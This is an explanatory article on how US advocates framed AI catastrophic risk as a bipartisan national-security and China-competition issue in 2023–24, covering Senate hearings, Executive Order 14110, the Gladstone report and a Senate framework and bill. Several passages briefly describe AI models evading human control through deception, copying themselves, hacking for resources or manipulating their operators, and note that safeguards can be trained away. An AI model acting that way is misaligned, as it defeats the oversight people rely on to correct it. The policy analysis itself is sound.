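# Framing strategies to keep AI catastrophic risk bipartisan in the United States, 2023–24

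## Why advocates wanted support from both parties

In 2023 and 2024, researchers and advocates pressed the United States government to guard against catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many feared that one party would adopt the cause and the other would reject it more or less on reflex, so that any policy they won would last only until the next change of government. To prevent this, some wanted to present AI catastrophe as a threat to national security, or safety rules as a way of staying ahead of China. Others advised keeping a distance from groups that conservatives saw as left-wing, or finding conservatives to make the case.

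The community concerned mainly with catastrophe is usually called AI safety. A separate community, usually called AI ethics, works mostly on bias, fairness, labour, privacy and other issues where AI already does harm.

### Misuse and loss of control

Writers divide the risk in different ways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, lists four kinds: malicious use, races between companies or armed forces, careless organizations, and "rogue" AIs that pursue undesirable goals of their own. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, puts malicious use in one category and groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability in another.

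Two terms are enough to discuss the politics of AI risk in 2023. Misuse means people using AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. A government can fight misuse by limiting access to the most dangerous systems and watching for people who would abuse them, which is familiar work for security agencies. With loss of control, by contrast, the danger lies in the system itself, so the burden of precautions falls on the companies building it, and most of the leading ones are American.

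### How the risk reached Washington

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the question of AI catastrophe had moved from specialist forums to the Senate. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". It also called for a regulator, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm.

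Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a narrower statement, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It made no policy demand, which probably helped the organizers collect signatures. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

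On May 16, between the letter and the statement, a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, opened with a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Blumenthal called the approach "very deeply and broadly bipartisan", and the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that the tone, at least, was bipartisan. But Blumenthal said his own "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs.

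The same subcommittee discussed extinction more fully on July 25, when it heard Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), each witness stresses a different part of the danger. Amodei stressed misuse. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. It found that existing models could supply some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that in 2025 several companies released new models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This fits Amodei's warning,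 though it does not show that a model can supply every step. Bengio told the senators that severe harm could come intentionally, from malicious actors, or unintentionally, from systems whose strategies depart from human values. Russell had spent most of the previous decade on the second problem, which he described as how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

Observers from the AI safety community had not expected the Senate hearing to discuss existential risk this much. One of them set out to copy a few relevant quotations and ended up with a long post, *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk).

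Hawley and Blumenthal shared a grievance against the big technology companies and regret over Congress's failure to regulate social media, but the two parties at the hearings did not share a single fear about AI. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and his idea of a dystopia was two or three corporations controlling AI and acting as governments unto themselves. The bill he and Blumenthal had introduced would deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that without early action Congress could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

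### Executive Order 14110

President Biden acted first, signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, with 27 of the requirements under safety and security. The other seven policy areas were innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The order therefore covered both the AI safety community's concerns and the AI ethics community's.

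The most important part of Biden's executive order for catastrophic risk was a duty to report. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was to require companies developing potentially dangerous models to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models misbehave. The duty did not require companies to obtain a licence or stop development. Until officials set other criteria, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Harris and Jaikaran observed that the general threshold was above most models then in use, and cited an estimate that GPT-4 fell just short of it. Biden also invoked the International Emergency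 Economic Powers Act for a separate rule under which American cloud providers would have to report foreigners who rented their machines to train large models.

An executive order was also a second choice to legislation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in its commentary *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the administration had fallen back on its own powers because Congress could not agree on a bill. The next president could revoke the order, and Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, after a campaign in which Republicans had attacked it. The order is item (ggg) of the 78 listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), whose preamble discusses diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but gives no reason specific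 to AI. Within days, Trump also told his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025).

### Framing, coding and party cues

Four terms recur in the arguments about how to avoid this kind of reversal. Framing is choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, and so which values and remedies come to mind. An advocate can describe an AI-designed virus as a failure of corporate responsibility or as a weapon for terrorists, and the listener will think of lawsuits in one case and intelligence agencies in the other. An issue is left-coded or right-coded when the public or politicians associate it with the left or the right, whatever its content. Partisan polarization happens when the two parties' positions on an issue move apart. The messenger is the person or organization delivering an argument.

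An issue's association with one party matters because most voters never study technical questions and instead use the positions of politicians they trust as a shortcut. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, cite research suggesting that on polarized issues people tend to adopt the view of their own party's leaders and rely less on the substance of the debate. This can reinforce itself, because once a leader takes a side and supporters follow, the next candidate who wants to depart from that position has to explain why to primary voters. On this account, an issue is easiest to keep neutral before any prominent leader has taken a side, and in 2023 that moment seemed to be passing.

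People in the AI safety community had two rough theories of how an issue becomes partisan. The simpler one was that parties define themselves against each other, so whichever takes up a cause first drives the other away from it. The other was that parties are coalitions. A group that wants something from government joins one party and trades support with the other groups in it, which gives the group's opponents a strong reason to join the other party. Careful wording and a balanced list of speakers could do a lot to prevent a partisan split if the first theory is right, but wording may only delay the split if the second is, because companies facing costly rules will look for allies however advocates describe the rules.

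### The argument for both parties

The case for bipartisanship rests on four premises:

1. Rules that prevent an AI catastrophe have to bind developers for many years, through several changes of administration.
2. Executive action cannot do this, since the next president can undo it, so Congress has to legislate.
3. Congress can pass such a law only with votes from both parties.
4. Once an issue becomes partisan, the votes from the second party disappear.

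The fate of Executive Order 14110 clearly bore out the second premise. The third rested on vote counts. Most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. In 2023 Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 seats, so they needed at least nine Republicans, and then a majority in a House that Republicans controlled. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority, but a licensing system for AI models would be unlikely to qualify. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but none produced a comprehensive law. They name Congress's lack of consensus as the main obstacle.

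To support the fourth premise, advocates usually pointed to climate change. As late as 2008, both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported capping greenhouse gas emissions and letting companies trade permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009 with eight Republican votes, but it never came to a vote in the Senate, where its supporters could not find 60 votes. Obama turned to regulation instead, and Trump's first administration repealed his main rule for power plants. In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to pass large subsidies for clean energy without any Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans used it to cut many of them back. The White House revoked Biden's order on "Tackling the Climate Crisis at Home and Abroad" in the same list as the AI order.

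Fossil fuel companies had an obvious interest in fighting climate policy, and many of them did. The parallel with AI is loose in this important respect, because the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Optimists took this to mean that AI would lack the organized opposition that had helped to split the parties on climate. Others in the community suspected that the companies had won over the moderate critics and left the rest afraid to speak. Either way, the statement called for no specific policy, so the signatures did not show how the companies would respond to a bill that could cost them money.

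### The argument for one committed party

Not everyone accepted that partisanship would be a disaster. The dispute goes back at least to Andrew Yang's campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, which centred on automation. Some people worried that if Yang won the nomination, Trump would take the opposite position on AI and bring his voters with him. Others replied that much major policy has come from one party pushing hard. They argued that a committed party brings activists and donors as well as votes, and can take small bureaucratic steps even when no law passes. Even out of power, it has ways to influence policy, as abortion and environmental politics both show. They also thought an idea that offends nobody is easy to ignore. They still preferred neutrality, other things being equal, but not enough to turn down a willing champion.

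American history gives some support to the case for relying on one party. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without Republican votes, and it survived in 2017 when repeal failed in the Senate by one vote. By then millions of people had insurance under it. The comparison is weak on this point, because even a law that prevented an AI catastrophe would give nobody a benefit they would notice losing. The bluntest answer to the one-party case was that support from half the country might make a movement feel important and still leave it unable to pass anything.

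How much advocates needed both parties depended largely on the policy. One friendly administration can pay for safety research or hire people to test models, and some of that work will outlast it. But a regime that can forbid a company to train a model has to survive administrations that dislike it, so it needs support from both parties. Advocates also needed both parties because neither could legislate alone in 2023 or 2024. Republicans then took control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress in January 2025, so a movement that had tied itself to the Democrats would have had its allies out of power.

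### Where opinion stood in 2023

All of this assumed that the issue had not yet become partisan, and the best evidence on that comes from local politicians. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local government, drew both samples at random, and both groups answered the same questions.

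Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. This halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16, which was encouraging for anyone hoping to keep the issue bipartisan.

Support for regulation rose significantly overall, but the rise among Republicans was not significantly larger than the rise among Democrats, so the narrowing of the gap may be partly chance. The two waves also surveyed different people, so the data can't show whether any particular Republican changed their mind. The gap between the parties was still larger than the change between the years. In the regression, Republicans' support was about 0.73 points lower than Democrats' on a scale from −2 to 2, while support rose by 0.37 points between the two years.

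Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations of AI. In the few areas where they differed significantly, physical health and quality of life, Republicans were slightly more pessimistic. But Democrats were significantly more supportive of 13 of the 15 specific policies in the survey. One of the 13 was regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", which 72% of all officials supported. Because the wording combines safety and fairness, the result does not show whether Republicans were less supportive of one, the other, or regulation itself. The survey also did not ask officials whether they would support measures against extinction or mass death. The Center for AI Safety cited a national poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but gave no breakdown by party.

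Hatz and colleagues studied local officials, and they caution against extending the results to state or federal politicians. They found a partisan gap over policy but little disagreement about the underlying risks, and they think this pattern could lead public opinion on AI to follow partisan cues more closely in future.

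## Presenting AI catastrophe as a national-security threat

Local officials in both parties had similar expectations of AI in 2023 but disagreed about how much the government should regulate it. Advocates who described AI catastrophe as a threat to national security hoped to avoid that disagreement. A Republican who distrusts regulators may still trust the armed forces, and will rarely question whether the federal government should use its power to stop a biological attack.

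National-security framing presents AI catastrophe as a threat that defence and security institutions must prevent. Advocates often mixed it with arguments about competition with China, but the two are separate. The competition argument rests on the fear that a rival will get ahead. Even if China had no AI industry, terrorists could use a model to design a virus, a company could accidentally release something dangerous, or an AI system could act against the people running it. Someone who accepts the security argument could even conclude that the United States should slow its own companies down.

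### The argument

The argument has three premises: both parties accept that the federal government must prevent attacks and disasters that could kill large numbers of Americans; the government already has laws and agencies for the job; and an AI catastrophe would be a disaster of this kind. If all three hold, advocates can, without misleading anyone, ask politicians of either party to apply a duty they already recognize to a new danger.

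It is safe to assume that both parties accept a duty to protect national security, though they may disagree about how to do it. Members of both parties wanted to prevent terrorism after 2001, and they still argue about surveillance. The assumption that the government already has the powers to address the threat is less secure. The Energy Department has expertise in nuclear weapons and Homeland Security studies biological threats, but in 2023 no agency had clear authority to stop a company from releasing a model. Whether AI catastrophe is accurately described as a national-security threat depends on which danger the advocate means, because many people who accept that terrorists might misuse AI doubt that the AI itself could escape control.

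### Wasil's meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, who was working on AI governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Wasil (writing as Orpheus) and hath, recounts the trip as an interview. Wasil had done little policy work before. He first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, most of whom had never talked to a congressional staffer, and one prominent figure told him outright not to go.

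He would introduce himself as someone working on global security risks from advanced AI, cite the one-sentence extinction statement once it was published, and sketch ideas for overseeing the most advanced models. Most staffers had no settled view and were eager to learn, though he had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some already worried about something like Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Staffers asked about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked to see draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some.

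Few of the concerned staffers worked on the issue. In about a tenth of the offices, staff said their member of Congress was very interested and might introduce a bill or help lead one. Wasil counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to advance legislation. Many of the others were glad somebody else was thinking about it.

The meetings show that staffers were willing to discuss the subject, but they are weak evidence that the security framing was the reason. Staffers are polite to visitors, as Wasil pointed out, and people who answer a cold email about AI are probably more curious about it than their colleagues. Nobody heard a different pitch for comparison. Wasil said that neither political leaning nor anything else really predicted sympathy, but four allies are too few to show a pattern.

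Wasil rarely made loss of control his main point. He listed it among other dangers, and later thought he should probably have emphasized it more. He also described a culture among AI policy people that discouraged advocates from telling officials what they actually believed, as opposed to what would be well received.

In a later review of the dialogue, Wasil saw little use in repeating that AI mattered for national security, because officials had accepted this by then. He wanted advocates to explain misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. He worried about Washington's standard response to a dangerous new technology, which is to develop it first so that no adversary can surprise the United States. That response makes sense if the danger comes from an adversary, but developing the technology first does not help if nobody can control it.

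### The definition in Biden's executive order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 did address loss of control. Its reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and work across a wide range of tasks. Such a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

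The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works mainly on defence, explained why in comments published by CNAS (2023): anyone with access to a trained model can often train the safeguards away for a few hundred dollars. CNAS listed all three examples as potential national-security risks, so at least one established defence institution was willing to group evasion of control with nuclear weapons.

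The clause on control had little practical effect, because the computing threshold initially determined which companies had to report, regardless of what their models could do. Companies had to disclose results on "self-replication or propagation", but at first only from tests they had chosen to run. Biden gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats their own section, with deadlines for Homeland Security, and told the Energy Department to build tools for detecting several kinds of weapons risk. He set up no comparable programme for loss of control. The clause is also worded loosely enough to cover a person who uses a model to deceive an inspector. Still, loss of control fitted under the Defense Production Act without obvious difficulty.

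### The Gladstone action plan

The State Department commissioned a much more ambitious attempt to treat both dangers as security problems. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, it hired Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, in November 2022. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), became public on March 11, 2024. It drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government, cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the leading laboratories. It carries a notice at the front that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

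Harris and colleagues described two routes to catastrophe, which they defined to include human extinction. A foreign power or criminal group could steal an advanced system from a poorly guarded American laboratory and turn it into a weapon. Or a laboratory could lose control of its own system, which might then escape "all human efforts to contain its impact". They argued that competition among the laboratories made both more likely.

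Their remedies came in stages:

- In the first one to three years the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on developers and control exports from the AI supply chain, while agencies trained staff and planned for emergencies.
- The government would also fund research on keeping very capable systems under control.
- Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license AI development, along with criminal and civil liability and emergency powers.
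- Finally the United States would seek a treaty regime, with an international agency to verify that countries complied.

Harris and colleagues compared levels of strictness using a "breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a state-of-the-art system from scratch. Arms-control experts use the same idea for the time a country would need to build a nuclear bomb. In one example, regulators would try to keep the timeline for a model equivalent to GPT-4 at 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

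Harris and colleagues show that an advocate can make a national-security argument and give loss of control equal weight. But they were contractors who did not need to win votes, and they conceded that some of the measures were unprecedented. A new regulator with licensing powers also differs greatly from applying existing laws through existing agencies, which was supposed to make the security argument attractive to conservatives.

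### The four senators' framework and bill

On April 16, 2024, four senators wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group to try to turn the security argument into legislation, and attached a "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks" (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The four were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent allied with the Democrats.

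The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would apply to future models above the computing threshold in Biden's order if they were general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields. Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power would check their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify an oversight body before training, build in safeguards, protect the model from theft and obtain a licence before release. The licence might allow open release of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

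*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office, presents a strong proposal for two Republicans to sign. The senators speak mostly of adversaries and bad actors, and Moran stresses keeping a competitive edge. Their letter also gives reasons to doubt that existing powers are enough. The senators cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to models that pose extreme risks, and one of their four options was a new agency, because the risks "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

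The senators left out loss of control. Officials deciding on a licence would consider only the four listed threats. The senators also summarized Biden's order as a response to weapons and cyber risks, without mentioning its clause on evading human control. The closest they came to covering loss of control was requiring the oversight body to study new risks and report to Congress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has long worked on loss of control, noticed the gap. MIRI (2024) welcomed the framework on May 17 as "an excellent first step", but asked above all for tests of "model autonomy". These would look for signs that a model could acquire resources by hacking, copy itself to another computer or manipulate the people running it. MIRI argued for early testing because such a model could do damage during training or internal use, before a licence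 required only at release would apply.

Romney seemed to think the danger went beyond misuse. In an interview for Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), he complained that no American regulation restricted actions that could have existential consequences, and said that he and others would like such regulation.

The bill that followed was narrower on this point than the framework. On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Instead of the framework's licence, it proposed a review office in the Commerce Department that could take up to 90 days to examine a model and then forbid its release. A company that broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a forbidden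 model could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill added radiological threats to the framework's list but barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Other dangers would be studied every two years.

In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the bill, presented it as a guard against both misuse and misalignment. This somewhat overstated its coverage of misalignment, a word that does not appear in the bill. A test for dangerous cyber skills might also catch a model able to break out of its developer's computers, but only if the developer wanted to release it. The bill defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so the review office could not stop a company from using a dangerous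 model internally.

The bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time. Because he would never face another primary, he could support things that his colleagues couldn't, which makes his sponsorship harder to interpret.

### From humanity to the nation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitization, the process by which a problem comes to be treated as a security threat. A speaker with some authority declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. If the audience agrees, the speaker gains room to break the usual rules, for example by keeping secrets, using emergency powers or cutting debate short. If the audience disagrees, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The theory applies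 whether or not the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues thought governments should usually try to keep issues in normal politics, or return them to it.

American politicians only partly treated AI as a national-security threat. Biden took the unusual step of using a defence law to make software companies disclose their plans, but he did not take control of the companies. The senators wanted an ordinary statute with written explanations and a right of appeal.

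The thing to be protected, which the theory calls the referent object, did change. In the extinction statement of May 2023 it was humanity. Romney still mentioned risks to "our humanity at large" when he presented the framework, but the letter he signed warned of terrorists or hostile states threatening US national security, and the bill's opening findings refer to harm to "the people of the United States". This shift fits an observation by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde that nations and states work much better as referent objects than humankind does, partly because rivalry with other groups strengthens each group's sense of itself.

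Treating AI catastrophe as a threat to the nation rather than to humanity changes how precautions are judged, even if the goal of preventing extinction stays the same. Extinction would kill every American, so a government that cares only about Americans has all the reason it needs to prevent it. But slowing down an American company is no worse than slowing down a foreign one if the aim is to protect humanity. When the aim is to protect the nation, America's technical lead is part of the protection, and any precaution that rivals don't share looks like a loss of security. The senators accordingly insisted that American companies must be able to keep an advantage over foreign adversaries.

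In his later review, Wasil accepted this and advised advocates to argue from American interests, since officials would judge even an international agreement that way. This advice would probably help advocates get meetings, but it also means that support for an agreement would last only as long as officials thought it served the United States.

### Whether misuse displaces loss of control

The senators' bill and Wasil's regret both suggest that a security framing draws attention to misuse at the expense of loss of control. A plausible reason is that people who hear AI is a security problem will ask security officials about it, and those officials know most about the adversaries they monitor. The senators supported their case with statements from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, and the material they quoted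 was mostly about what bad actors might do.

Defenders of the framing can answer that precautions against misuse also help against loss of control. MIRI itself expected that measures to prevent the theft of a model would, at least at first, also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Records of large computing clusters and training runs would help with both dangers. An office that tests for weapons risks would employ people who could later test for loss of control.

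This answer works better for computer security than for testing. MIRI explained that a test for misuse has to find out what a person can get a model to do, while a test for autonomy has to cover everything the model might do, which is much harder. Skill at testing for misuse will not automatically produce skill at testing for autonomy. The office in the senators' bill could not have expanded into autonomy testing either, because the bill forbade it to require the tests.

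The stronger defence is that the executive branch included both dangers while keeping security language. In October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which his executive order had called for. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks, and whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the building of other models that could.

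The national-security framing does not force anyone to drop loss of control. The sponsors who needed votes in Congress did drop it, but they may simply have found the evidence on misuse more convincing, and one bill is weak evidence of a general pattern. Later policy is consistent with that pattern, though. Donald Trump's June 2026 order provides for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

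### Who decides what is safe

Another worry is that if AI safety becomes a matter of national security, security agencies will decide what counts as safe. Biden's October 2024 memorandum gives this some support. Under it, the National Security Agency was to run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to lead on nuclear ones. But Biden kept the civilian AI Safety Institute as the main contact for companies, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes an official who called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter".

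This arrangement makes sense because only people with access to nuclear secrets can tell whether a model has worked one out. It is harder to justify when the government itself wants to use a model. The memorandum gave the institute no role in evaluating systems for national-security use, and left that job to the agencies that wanted to use them. According to CSIS, a companion framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive precautions that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", subject to yearly review. One of the memorandum's main aims was to get these same agencies to adopt AI faster. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw no conflict, and argued that confidence in a system's safety would let them move more quickly. That may be true when the tests go well, but when they go badly, the agency that wants the system would also have to make the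 decision to wait.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organizations are taking over decisions about how much risk is acceptable in military systems, and that this lowers standards. Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of good practice from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. In Starr's account, technical experts estimate the risks, and society decides through its representatives how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can then produce a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Khlaaf and Myers West object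 that AI developers have adopted the term but dropped the limit. A developer may promise that its models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe. They also argue that talk of an arms race and of extinction serves to justify rushing unreliable models into military use.

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about missing limits is strong. Their account of motives fits companies with military customers much better than a group like MIRI, which wanted mandatory outside audits because laboratories should not be "grading their own homework". They also dismiss loss of control as speculative, which many in AI safety dispute. But their argument is compatible with the worry about security agencies, because the public has little say in the standard whether the military or its suppliers set it.

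The clearest example of a security agency overruling a developer came in 2026. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, which led to a ban on government use of its technology.

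Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. A federal court in California provisionally blocked one in March and ruled against it in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The other rested on a 2018 procurement security law that lets companies go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on March 9, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

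People worried about loss of control see a developer's ability to restrict or correct its model as one of the main safeguards. Anthropic insisted on restrictions, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a security risk. The advocates of 2023 did not cause this, since the dispute was about a military contract, the procurement law was older than ChatGPT, and Anthropic's two exceptions were not mainly about extinction. But the two judges' questions suggest how hard it can be to challenge a defence secretary who calls something a security risk, even when the dispute began with a company's limits on its own technology.

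## Presenting AI safety as a way to compete with China

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman warned that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or somebody else got ahead. Congressional staff raised the same worry with Wasil that spring. Advocates of safety rules needed a reply, and by the end of 2024 they were using several, not all of them consistent with one another.

China-competition framing presents AI policy, including safety policy, as a means of staying ahead of China. Four separate claims often travelled together under it:

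- Regulating American companies will not hand China the lead.
- The United States should keep advanced chips and the most capable models out of China's hands.
- The United States must win, because only a country well ahead can afford to be careful.
- An AI that nobody controls threatens American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one does.

A senator could agree with all four arguments in one meeting, but only the argument for winning first gives American companies a reason to speed up. That argument also needs the most evidence.

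### Regulation and China's lag

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, addressed Altman's warning. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board. Ding, a political scientist, publishes a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. According to CSET's summary, Toner thought the fear was overblown because Chinese developers lagged behind American ones, relied heavily on their research and technology, and faced tighter political and economic constraints at home. A rule that slowed American laboratories somewhat would not automatically make China the leader.

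Beijing was already regulating its own companies. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described China as leading the way, with rules for algorithms and chatbots. Many of these rules concerned control over information, so they are poor evidence that Chinese officials feared a catastrophe in 2023. They do show that officials would burden their own industry for a reason they considered good enough.

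Toner, Xiao and Ding were correcting what they saw as a factual mistake, and there is no sign that they chose the argument for its appeal to conservatives. Advocates still found it useful. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The AI Race* featured Ding and the journalist Karen Hao to answer the question "What about China?" The argument supports regulation at home by removing an objection to slowing down, but it doesn't give a reason to slow down or speed up.

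### Export controls and laboratory security

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, would gain permanent dominance. Advocates of AI safety gave this existing policy a second justification.

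The controls are meant to improve safety by restricting the supply of advanced chips. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of these chips, and companies in the United States and allied countries design and make nearly all the best ones. A laboratory short of chips runs fewer experiments and trains smaller models, so it falls behind. The leading laboratories should then feel less pressure to rush, and governments should have fewer developers to watch.

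Somebody who steals a finished model's parameters, also called its weights, gets the model without needing the chips or research that produced it. *Summary of Situational Awareness* says that American safety precautions would be mostly irrelevant if somebody else stole the weights of an AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already.

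Anthropic has argued hardest for chip controls. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who had joined the company, told senators that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. He also criticized Biden for acting too slowly, which may have helped with Republicans.

Anthropic appears to be sincere, but it also stands to gain. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. American conservatives were also suspicious. A commentary in The Daily Wire agreed that the government should close loopholes and stop smuggling, but accused Anthropic of using export controls as "a rhetorical cudgel" for broader regulation that would entrench its position. Evidently, people can support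 the chip policy without accepting the safety rules that come with it.

Export controls are meant to slow China's AI development. They do not determine the pace of American development, although tight security would probably slow American laboratories somewhat.

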